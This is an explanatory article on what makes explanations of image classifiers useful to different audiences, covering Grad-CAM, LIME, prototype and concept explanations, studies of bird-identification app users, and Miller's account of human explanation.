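# What makes an explanation of an image classifier useful to its human audience

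## Image classifiers and the kinds of explanation they are given

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "husky" and "wolf", or the names of 200 bird species. The label with the highest score is the program's answer. Developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers are correct, so the developers do not write the rules that connect pixels to labels.

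An explanation of a classifier is an additional output (a coloured overlay, a list, a sentence) meant to show a person why the classifier gave the label it gave. People want explanations for several reasons. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a study of how people use visual explanations, mentions tracing a model's reasoning, checking that its predictions rest on the right reasons and deciding how much confidence to place in it. Whether an explanation helps with any of these depends on the person receiving it, what the classifier computes and how much of that computation the explanation conveys.

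### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a photo as a grid of numbers. Most of the older research on explanation used convolutional neural networks, which pass this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous layer and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a feature map, a small grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in the deeper layers to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The final layers combine these responses into one raw score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

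Anyone who has the model can print out every weight, but the printout doesn't explain the classifier's decisions. A weight in the middle of the network multiplies a number that itself depends on thousands of earlier weights, and no single weight stands for "stripes". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) attributes the difficulty to the lack of intuitive parts in deep networks, some of which have more than 200 layers. It adds that the only fully faithful explanation of a model would arguably be a description of the entire model, which for a deep network nobody could take in. Every usable explanation therefore leaves out most of the computation, and methods differ in what they keep.

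### The husky and the wolf

A classifier can give the right label for a reason that will lead to errors on later images. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. The experimenters hand-picked 20 training photos of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from Google's image network Inception. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

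"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that labels photos as wolves or huskies. 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photos with explanations from LIME. LIME divides a photo into patches of similar pixels, hides different combinations of patches, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The explanation shows the patches with the largest weights. For the misclassified husky, these were patches of snow. After seeing the explanations,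 25 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and only three still trusted it.

The experiment was small, and the researchers planted the flaw. The students had the training to know what a misleading correlation is. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. But the example shows that a classifier can get most answers right while using a bad rule. This one would score well on any set of test photos where wolves usually stand in snow.

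### One sparrow, five explanations

The example used from here on is harder for the human eye. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to decide whether a photo showed a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow. Both are small, brown, streaky birds of North American grassland. The Savannah is whitish below with brown streaks and has a white throat, while Le Conte's has a buffy orange-yellow face and breast. The photos come from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species (*HSFM*, 2026).

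Suppose a classifier labels one of these photos "Savannah". A heatmap would colour the photo most strongly where it counted most towards that label, perhaps on the chest and throat. A prototype explanation would draw a box around the chest and show next to it the chest of another Savannah sparrow, cropped from a training photo, with a score for how closely the two match.

A concept-based explanation would list properties that a person can name, with a striped chest and a white throat marked as detected and a warm-coloured chest as not detected. A counterfactual image would be a version of the photo altered just enough for the classifier to switch to "Le Conte's", perhaps with a buff, less streaked chest. A written reason would be a sentence such as "This is a Savannah sparrow because it has a streaked chest and a white throat."

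If a heatmap is bright on the bird's chest, the viewer still has to guess whether the classifier used the streaks, the colour or the shape. A concept list names the property, but only if it is on the list. Bogani and colleagues' classifier uses six concepts, all of them features of the bird. If its "striped chest" detector actually responds to the grass behind the bird, the list can't show that because it has no entry for grass, but a heatmap might. Heatmaps also can't show some properties that affect the whole image. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The tint is everywhere, so no selection of patches can express it.

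### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM is the heatmap method that a reader of this literature has to know. It works on an already trained convolutional network and requires one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

The method first runs the photo through the network and keeps the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, written $A^k$ for map number $k$, and the raw score (before softmax) $y^c$ for the label $c$ that needs explaining. Selvaraju and colleagues choose this layer because its maps capture fairly high-level content and still record where in the photo it was, while later layers lose the positions.

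Next comes the gradient, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. It measures how much the score for "Savannah" would rise if the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ went up by a tiny amount. Averaging it over all $Z$ positions of the map gives a single weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive $\alpha_k^c$ means that more of whatever map $k$ responds to would push the score for label $c$ up. The method then adds up all the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative result to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

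$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, software stretches this small grid to the size of the photo and displays it as colour.

In an example with invented numbers, one map responds to streaks and has weight 2 for "Savannah", and another responds to buff colouring and has weight −1. In a cell over the chest, the streak map has the value 3 and the buff map has the value 1, so the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the cell lights up. In a cell over the face, the values are 0 and 2, so the sum is −2. ReLU turns this into 0, and the cell stays dark. A real network has hundreds of unlabelled maps like these.

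The ReLU limits the map to regions that support the label. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes spread beyond the labelled object. Reversing the sign of the gradient produces a map of the regions that count against the label.

The resulting map is coarse. For VGG-16 and AlexNet, two networks common at the time, it has 14 × 14 cells, and a sparrow's throat may fill less than one of them. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate the cat in a photo without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". To address this, they propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the map with the output of a finer pixel-level method so that details like stripes show up. They stress that Grad-CAM separates labels well, and in a photo with a cat and a dog the two maps do land on different animals. But the sparrow photo has only one animal, so the maps for "Savannah"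 and "Le Conte's" could easily cover the same chest, and the viewer would then learn very little from comparing them.

Heatmaps can be very effective when the question is which part of an image a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each word. It did well on held-out images from the same source but reached only 82% on their test set. The heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles, and a count of the training images showed why: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained model reached 90%. This flaw was unintentional, unlike the snow in the earlier example. The heatmaps helped developers who could change the training data, and the experiments described later examine whether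 they help anyone else.

### Added afterwards or built in, one photo or the whole model

Grad-CAM and LIME are post hoc methods, which explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained. Other models are interpretable by design, meaning that developers built them so that the steps leading to the label are themselves the explanation. Both kinds of explanation can be heatmaps. BagNet, one of the models that Kim and colleagues tested, is interpretable by design and computes its scores from its heatmaps. It collects evidence for each label from small regions of the photo, adds it up, and picks the label with the highest total.

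Prototype explanations usually come from models designed to be interpretable. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, compares the photo with them, and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. A concept bottleneck model similarly bases its prediction on concepts. One part, $g$, turns the image $x$ into concept values, and another, $f$, computes the label from those values alone, so the prediction is $y = f(g(x))$.

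Building the explanation into the model can reduce accuracy. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, required developers to replace the network's last layers and retrain it, which in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison raised the error of VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photos, from 30.4% to 33.4%. An explanation "by design" can also leave part of the model unexplained. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow classifier computes the label from the six concepts with a weighted sum that anyone could check by hand, but it gets the concepts from the pixels through CLIP, a large pretrained image network that is as hard to interpret as any other deep network.

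Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one image, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. In the sparrow classifier, the list of concepts detected in a particular photo is local. The weights that set how much a striped chest counts towards "Savannah" are the same for every photo, so they are global, at least for that last step. Grad-CAM maps are local, and so was each explanation in the husky experiment, although the students used ten of them to judge the whole classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* proposes a systematic way to do this by selecting a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect, but it leaves open how to make the selection for images.

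### Image classification in 2026

Much of the evidence about people and explanations comes from models that are no longer the strongest. The Grad-CAM experiments used VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the four methods Kim and colleagues tested with nearly 1,000 participants also predate the current generation. Networks trained on a fixed set of labels are still used and very accurate, but other kinds of model now classify images too. Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text and classify a photo by measuring how well it matches the name of each label. Multimodal language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures, answer in words.

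If the model answers in words, such as "small brown songbird", someone has to decide which label on the list that counts as. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on ImageNet. One is to let the model describe the photo freely, then convert the description to the label whose name is closest in meaning. Another is to give the model all 1,000 labels and ask for one, again converting any answer that isn't on the list. They also corrected the labels of 31,250 photos from 625 of the classes, because the original labels contain many errors and often name only one of several objects in view.

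| Model | How it arrives at a label | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | network trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | matches the photo with label names | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | chooses from the list in words | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | describes freely, then conversion | 68.7% | 76.7% |

The conventional network still comes first, though by a smaller margin than with the original labels. The ranking reverses on single-object photos whose original label was wrong. GPT-4o gets 38% of these right and EVA-02 only 27%, probably because EVA-02 learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects, which would be a milder form of the snow problem. The figures probably understate what multimodal models can do now, since the only closed model in the comparison was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.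 They are also little guide to performance on sparrows, because Kisel and colleagues left out most of the wildlife classes that take an expert to label.

The change of systems affects which explanations a person can get. Grad-CAM needs the network's feature maps and gradients, which companies do not normally release for closed models. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but these must include a score that changes when a patch of the image is removed, and a chatbot's one-line answer doesn't provide one. A multimodal model can readily give a written reason. If a user asks why the bird is a Savannah sparrow, the model answers with a fluent sentence about its chest and throat. The same network generates that sentence, and nothing in how it does so guarantees that the chest and throat affected the label.

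## Useful to whom, and for what

A sentence about a streaked chest and a white throat might teach a beginner to tell two sparrows apart but not help a developer find a fault in the classifier. Usefulness therefore depends on the audience and the task. Here, an explanation is useful if it lets a given audience do a given task better than they would without it.

### Audience, task, comparison

Let $P(a, t \mid x)$ stand for how well audience $a$ does task $t$, on average, when it has the information $x$. The usefulness of an explanation $e$ is the difference

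$$U(e; a, t) = P(a, t \mid \text{photo, label}, e) - P(a, t \mid \text{photo, label})$$

When people see the photo and the classifier's label both with and without the explanation, the difference in their accuracy comes from the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners name the right sparrow in 70% of photos when they see only the photo and label, and in 76% when they also see a list of concepts. The list raises their accuracy by six percentage points. It doesn't improve the accuracy of ornithologists who score 97% either way.

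If the claim is "the list is useful", with no audience named, the result for beginners supports it, the result for ornithologists contradicts it, and no further experiment could settle it. Leaving out the comparison is just as bad, because a score of 76% alone could mean that the list helped, did harm or made no difference.

The same explanation can help people with one task and hurt them with another. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and their collaborators asked laypeople to guess what a model would predict for an apartment's price, then showed them the prediction and asked what they thought the apartment would sell for. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or a black box. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions.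 But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the model had made a sizeable mistake, probably because of information overload.

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach conclude that anyone who calls a system intelligible should state and test hypotheses about particular people and their goals. The definition above is narrower than some people will want. It doesn't count satisfying curiosity as a use, and a person refused a loan may have a right to reasons even if the reasons don't help them do anything.

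### Telling audiences apart

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role. Creators build the system and want to improve it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors use those outputs to make decisions, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are people whose personal data is in the training set, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles. For example, a birdwatcher who photographs a sparrow and reads the classifier's label is both operator and executor.

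In a hospital, these roles usually fall to different people. The developer of a classifier for skin photos understands neural networks and has to find the classifier's faults, while a dermatologist uses knowledge of skin to choose a treatment. The patient, who may know neither subject, has to decide whether to agree to the treatment, and an auditor has to establish whether the system meets a standard. The roles aren't always clear even here, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. They also point out that the goals can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants who know this will manipulate the score.

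Other typologies use fewer groups. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found three roles among people working on interpretability in industry: model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that such labels confuse what people know with what they need. "Consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations. An auditor may want the same detail about single predictions as a developer while knowing much less about machine learning. A scale from novice to expert has a similar problem because it leaves out what people learn from experience.

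Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (knowing how to use the tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting in which people use the system. Someone who has watched sparrows for ten summers has a lot of personal knowledge of the subject but may know nothing about machine learning. Needs range from long-term goals through shorter-term objectives to immediate tasks. This scheme is harder to remember than a list of roles, but it suits the definition of usefulness better because an experimenter can vary the audience while keeping the task the same.

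### What people ask

Designers can also start from people's questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so an explanation that satisfies one person can fail another who asked something else. They reviewed the technical literature, compiled a bank of questions that existing methods can address, and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The questions fall into nine categories, illustrated here with the sparrow photo.

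| Category | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why "Savannah"? | a heatmap or a prototype |
| Why not | Why not "Le Conte's"? | a counterfactual image |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the label to be "Le Conte's"? | a counterfactual image |
| How to still be this | How different could the bird look and still be "Savannah"? | typical photos with the same label |
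| What if | What if the chest had no streaks? | a display of how the score changes with a feature |
| How | How does the classifier tell sparrows apart in general? | the weights of the whole model |
| Input, output, performance | What was it trained on, which labels can it give, and how often is it right? | facts about the system |

In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of explanation method, the design and the evaluation. They tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

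The 2020 paper matches methods to questions based on the literature and on review by four other experts. Users may still find a matched method's answer unsatisfactory. The paper lists heatmaps under "why", for instance, but three of the birdwatchers in the next study said heatmaps don't answer that question. One asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

### What users of a bird app wanted

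Merlin is a free phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each in July and August 2022. They chose participants to cover every combination of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI, with no more than three people in each. Participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to people who worked with them, and from people who didn't know that Merlin uses AI to people who developed AI systems for a living.

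The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up explanations and told participants that these did not show how the app really works. Each participant saw three real identifications: a correct one, a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and a mistake that no person would make. Each identification came with a heatmap, a set of similar training photos, a list of concepts with numerical weights, and a set of prototypes with their boxes on the photo.

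Before showing the mock-ups, the interviewers asked what participants wanted to know, using the nine categories of Liao, Gruen and Miller plus a tenth on transparency. Participants said they were curious about nearly everything, but most said they would make very little effort to find out. The exceptions were three people who develop AI systems and three with an unusually strong interest in birds. One participant preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

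All 20 users wanted information that would help them use the app better. Eight wanted the app to show its confidence in an identification. One wanted it to mark when in a recording it detected each species, because several birds often sing at once.

After seeing the mock-ups, participants described more specific plans for using explanations. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, and seven wanted to judge when to believe the app. Four hoped to find out how to take better photos or recordings. Three, all with a strong AI background, wanted to give the developers more precise feedback, for example by tapping a box and reporting that it contained part of a tree. An explanation can suit one of these tasks and fail at another. A participant who wanted to take better photos asked about heatmaps and similar photos, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

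Fourteen participants chose prototypes as their favourite. They liked that the boxes pointed to parts of the bird, as birders do when they teach each other, and that prototypes needed no technical vocabulary. The complaints were about clutter and dull prototypes such as feet, which rarely distinguish species. Concept lists were also popular for their focus on parts. Heatmaps divided people most, and ten participants found them too coarse or uninformative, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Similar photos were easy to understand, but people had to guess which features had counted. Four participants said these photos added little to the reference photos that Merlin already shows. The baseline for judging an explanation in Merlin is therefore the current app, including its reference photos.

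Knowledge of AI affected how people reacted to the numbers in the concept list. Kim and colleagues report that people with little AI background found them overwhelming, while those with a strong background found all four formats intuitive and sometimes wanted more numbers. However, one of the four people who disliked the list for this reason works with AI every day. Knowledge of birds affected what people thought of the concepts themselves. Four participants, all with medium or high knowledge, called entries such as "long beak" and "white body" too general and wanted the terms birders use, such as "wingbars". Kim and colleagues suggest combining two formats by putting prototype boxes on the photo that each open a short description when tapped, with the numbers available to anyone who wants them.

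These results come from interviews about mock-ups. The study didn't measure whether explanations changed how well people identified birds, so the interviews point to tasks worth testing but can't show that prototypes are useful for any of them. All the participants were active users, many of them recruited through birding and AI groups, and they were probably keener to learn than most people who open the app. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations helped non-experts learn to distinguish birds, but the learners only had to choose between two species.

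### Trusting the app, checking the bird

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what the same interviews found about trust. Participants generally trusted Merlin, and most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. But many still checked individual identifications. They were more sceptical if the species was rare in the area or if the bird was one of the small brown ones that even ornithologists struggle with, like both sparrows in the running example. Some compared their photo with Merlin's reference photos, feature by feature, and some asked other birders. Four disregarded any identification they could not confirm.

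Three participants said they knew too little about birds to tell whether the app was right. Two of them had a strong AI background, which evidently didn't make up for not knowing birds. To help these users catch wrong labels, an explanation would have to give them something they can check without expert knowledge.

The same person's decision about using the same app could change with the task. In everyday use, participants never decided against using Merlin. The interviewers then asked them to imagine that a vet needed to know a sick bird's species to treat it. Some said they would try the app, and one of them would triple-check the answer. Others doubted that it could identify the bird, because sick birds are often young and hard to identify, and the training photos probably include few of them. In an imagined game show with money at stake, several said they would use Merlin only if they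 had to answer quickly or identify a bird by its song.

### One heatmap, two readers

In one of its real mistakes, Merlin labeled a Marsh Wren as a House Wren. A participant who knew a lot about both birds and AI could tell what had gone wrong because the mock-up heatmap did not highlight the white eyebrow that Marsh Wrens have and House Wrens lack. Another participant, fairly new to birding, said that a heatmap would increase their confidence if it showed the AI "looking at the right things". Although this participant was speaking generally, a heatmap that covers the bird and ignores the background meets that standard even when, as here, the label is wrong.

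If a real classifier produced such a map, a developer would learn something from the map if they suspected that the classifier relied on the background, as the husky classifier relied on snow. The beginner might accept a wrong label they would otherwise have doubted. In the notation above, $U$ would be positive for the developer's task and negative for the beginner's. Two participants raised a similar worry. One said that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, because they would remember the wrong bird. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but experiments on reliance might show this.

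### An audience that cannot see the picture

Heatmaps and prototype explanations are no use to people who can't see them, however accurately they show what the classifier relied on. Software can read a concept list or a written reason aloud, but listeners who can't see the photo can't check whether a bird's chest really is striped. They also can't do the check that Merlin's users described, which was to compare their own photo with a reference photo.

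*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study, provides evidence on what blind people need from a related kind of system. It examined Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them but does not explain why a classifier chose a label. Eleven people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, practised with the app in a lab, used it in daily life for ten days and then discussed their experiences in an interview. The researchers analysed 418 interactions.

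The app's answers were more than ten times as long as what people typed or said. A typical conversation had three turns, and the longest had 21. Robinson (2026), writing for the university's news site, explains that the app opens every conversation with a description of the whole photo, which more than half of the participants called a serious problem. Someone who hears the description read aloud can't skim it and has to wait for the relevant detail. One woman who only wanted to find her keys got "a bunch of information that I did not want". A man cooking sausages asked roughly four times whether they were brown yet. The app told him about the remaining pink spots, but he would have preferred to be told, for example, to keep cooking for another five minutes.

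Some participants worked around this by telling the app what they were trying to do, and one woman checked her bread dough by asking about its size, surface, air bubbles and flour one at a time, which took longer but made her more certain of the result. Participants also wanted shorter answers when in a hurry, and ways to verify answers when a mistake would be serious. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much any of this improved people's results. It does show that a description of an audience should include the form in which people receive information, as well as what they know. The same would apply to explanations of a classifier's label.

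### Rewriting one explanation for several readers

If audiences differ this much, a developer could keep the evidence the same and rewrite the explanation for each one. Language models make this easy, and several systems now attempt it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which writes explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It explains predictions of diabetes and stroke made from tables of patient data, so it applies to images only by analogy.

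XstrAI starts from SHAP, a method that gives each input, such as age or body mass index, a share of the credit for moving the prediction up or down. These shares and the prediction are stored in a fixed record, which is the same for all three audiences. One language model plans the text for a given reader, another step writes it, and a separate model checks it against the record and can return it up to two times. In one case, the check caught a text for a stroke patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the prediction down.

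One objection to tailoring is that a writer who can choose what to mention, in what order and in what tone may please the reader while misrepresenting the model. Musicco and colleagues answer that only the presentation varies, while the evidence stays fixed and the reviewer compares each text with it.

Their own measurements suggest that this safeguard is incomplete. They used a language model to identify whether each text presented a factor as raising or lowering the risk. The texts for clinicians and data scientists agreed with the record completely, but those for patients scored only 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple prompt that just named the intended reader scored 0.99 for patients, so writing for them doesn't require this loss of accuracy. Yet when three other language models ranked the texts by how well they suited patients, XstrAI's came first even though they agreed less with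 the record, with an estimated 84% chance of beating the best of the simple versions.

The patient texts also move factors that a person can change, such as body mass index, ahead of those they can't, such as age. This order is reasonable if the patient is deciding what to do next, but misleading if they want to know what counted most in the prediction. Body mass index is also only an input to the model here, so changing it may not change the person's health as the model predicts.

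In the test with people, only five readers per audience rated texts written for their own group, with no generic version for comparison. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave an average of 4.3 for usefulness, and the laypeople who stood in for patients gave 3.5. The ratings measure how readers felt about the texts, so they can't show that tailoring helped anyone do anything.

Testing what readers can do with a tailored text answers the objection better. For the sparrow classifier, a developer could get all six concepts with their weights, and a beginner only the streaked chest and the white throat. Both should still be able to say whether a warm-coloured chest would have counted for or against "Savannah". If the beginner gets this wrong, the shorter version left out something they needed, even if they liked it.

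## What people look for in an explanation

Beginners and developers need different explanations, but they may still share some expectations of any explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) looked for such expectations in more than 250 philosophy, psychology and cognitive science publications on how people explain things to each other. He did this because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In his view, the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

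Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He concentrates on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and highlights four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They pick one or two causes from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical generalisations. Finally, they explain in conversation and adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

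Christoph Molnar's *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, turns this survey into a list of criteria with advice for machine learning. A human-friendly explanation is contrastive, selected, social, focused on the abnormal, truthful, consistent with the listener's prior beliefs, and general and probable. The list is for laypeople and people with little time. Molnar tells anyone who is debugging a model, or is legally required to state every factor, to ignore the list and ask for a complete account of the causes.

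### The criteria applied to a sparrow

An explanation is contrastive if it shows why the classifier gave this label rather than a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. "It is small and brown" is a reasonable answer for someone who wonders why the bird isn't a gull, but useless to someone who suspects a Le Conte's sparrow, which is also small and brown. That person needs to know about the breast colour. A counterfactual image is contrastive by construction. A concept list can be contrastive if it includes only the concepts that count differently for the two labels. A single heatmap has no foil, so it isn't contrastive.

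A selected explanation is short. Molnar recommends giving one to three reasons, even if the model is more complicated, and thinks LIME does this well. A written reason is usually short already, but a list of concepts or a set of prototypes has to be cut down. There is often more than one correct way to do this, so one short explanation of a prediction might mention the chest and another the throat, and both could be true.

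People also prefer abnormal causes. Molnar's example is a student who hasn't studied and has a 10% chance of passing if the teacher asks questions. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100, we blame the student for failing, but if the teacher questions only two in 100, we say the student failed because the teacher asked, although the student was just as badly prepared. Similarly, if a classifier labels a Savannah sparrow "Le Conte's" because the evening sun turned its breast orange, a person would mention the light, even if the bill's shape counted just as much. None of the five forms of explanation picks out an unusual cause by itself, since that requires comparing the photo with typical training photos.

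When nothing unusual has happened, people accept an explanation that covers many cases. Molnar measures this generality by support, the share of cases to which the explanation applies. If 54 of 60 Savannah photos show a streaked chest, the explanation "it has a streaked chest" has a support of 0.9 among them. He admits that this criterion contradicts the preference for abnormal causes, and he resolves the conflict by favoring an abnormal cause when there is one.

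The social criterion is about the exchange between an explainer and the person asking. Miller illustrates it with an imaginary classifier of arthropods, such as spiders and insects. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it got that number, it highlights the legs it counted. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods. A heatmap could help with at most one of these answers. A multimodal chatbot could hold the whole conversation today, but saying that it counted eight legs would explain the label only if it did count them.

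A truthful explanation also holds in other cases. If the white throat moved this photo towards "Savannah", a white throat should do the same in similar photos. Molnar calls this fidelity. It is close to faithfulness, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways. He finds it disturbing that people care less about fidelity than about whether an explanation is short, contrastive and suited to them.

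Finally, people tend to discount explanations that contradict what they already believe. Birdwatchers expect plumage to matter, so they will accept a streaked chest as a reason but may dismiss dry grass in the background. A concept list that contains only features of the bird is always consistent with their beliefs, whatever features the classifier used.

### From human explanations to machine explanations

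Miller's survey is about people. To get from there to advice about classifiers takes an argument:

1. People explain things to each other contrastively, selectively and in conversation.
2. People take in such explanations more easily than complete accounts of the causes.
3. So explanations of classifiers should have these features.

The first premise is well supported for everyday explanations. In one experiment that Miller describes, people watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they followed the path the ball would have taken, so they were comparing what happened with an alternative. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, which the argument doesn't depend on, that all causal explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) mentions the philosopher Ruben, who doubts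 this and thinks that traditional theories can handle contrast anyway.

People also ask questions other than "why". Molnar says that most "how" questions can be turned into "why" questions, but "How often is it right?" can't. Some Merlin users wanted to see the app's confidence. This is consistent with Miller's point that a probability is a poor explanation of why something happened. But a designer who hid probabilities because "probabilities probably don't matter" would be removing something that users asked for.

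Mittelstadt and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations, and not only because they involve fewer causal steps. Molnar gives the example of a doctor who asks why a drug failed. The complete answer might include ten years of disease, 11 over-expressed genes and a body that breaks the drug down quickly. The contrastive answer is easier to take in: this patient has a combination of genes that a similar patient, for whom the drug worked, does not have.

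An explanation can be easy to understand and still not help anyone do their task. To reach its conclusion, the argument therefore also needs the premise that easier explanations lead to better performance, which has to be tested for each task. Explaining a classifier also differs from explaining one's own judgment to another person. When a birder tells a beginner to look at the throat, both can see the throat, and the birder probably used it to identify the bird, but a classifier can rely on things that neither of them would notice.

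Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and therefore expect the kind of explanation a person would give. If so, people may misread an explanation that ignores their expectations, for example by taking a heatmap for "Savannah" as a reason against "Le Conte's". This is a good reason for designers to know Miller's findings, but it doesn't follow that they should always give people the kind of explanation they expect.

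### Approximate models and why-questions

Many methods don't produce explanations of this kind. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most research on explainable AI produces simplified models of the classifier, which are closer to scientific models than to answers to a why-question. Newtonian physics works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, so an engineer has to know its limits. Similarly, LIME's weighted sum approximates the classifier only for variations of one photo. An expert who knows its limits can use the sum to answer "what if" questions. A layperson given this "do it yourself kit", as the paper calls it, may not realise that the approximation fails for other photos.

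The comparison is often built into the explanation method, so the viewer neither chooses it nor sees it. To measure how much a patch of an image matters, software has to replace the patch with something. If it uses plain grey, patches that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it blurs the patch, fine texture disappears but colour remains, so the classifier seems to use only texture. Blurring a sparrow, for example, would remove the streaks but leave the buff colour, so only the streaks would appear to matter even if the classifier relied on both.

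Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer methods that compute a contrast directly. One of these searches for an alternative input $c$ that is as close as possible to the original $x$ but gets a chosen score $T$ from the classifier $f$:

$$\arg\min_c \max_\lambda \; \lambda\,(f(c) - T)^2 + d(c, x)$$

The first term penalises any difference between the score of $c$ and the target, and the second, $d$, is the distance from the original. The search uses the classifier's own score, so it doesn't rely on an approximate model. However, it returns only one alternative, which may not be the one the user cares about. For images, Mittelstadt and colleagues note a link to adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to flip a label and are often too small to see. The closest image that the classifier labels "Le Conte's" could therefore look identical to the original Savannah photo, so a counterfactual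 image also has to change something that people can recognise.

### Weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a method from the literature on human explanation. They wanted explanations to be contrastive, to rule out every alternative, to consist of simple parts, to use quantities that are easy to understand, and to include only the most relevant facts. Their method uses the weight of evidence, an older idea from statistics. For a feature $e$ and two labels $h$ and $h'$, it is

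$$\text{woe}(h/h' : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a striped chest is 0.9 for Savannah sparrows and 0.2 for Le Conte's sparrows. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.5. Because the weight is positive, the stripes count in favour of "Savannah". If stripes were equally likely in both species, the ratio would be 1 and the weight would be zero.

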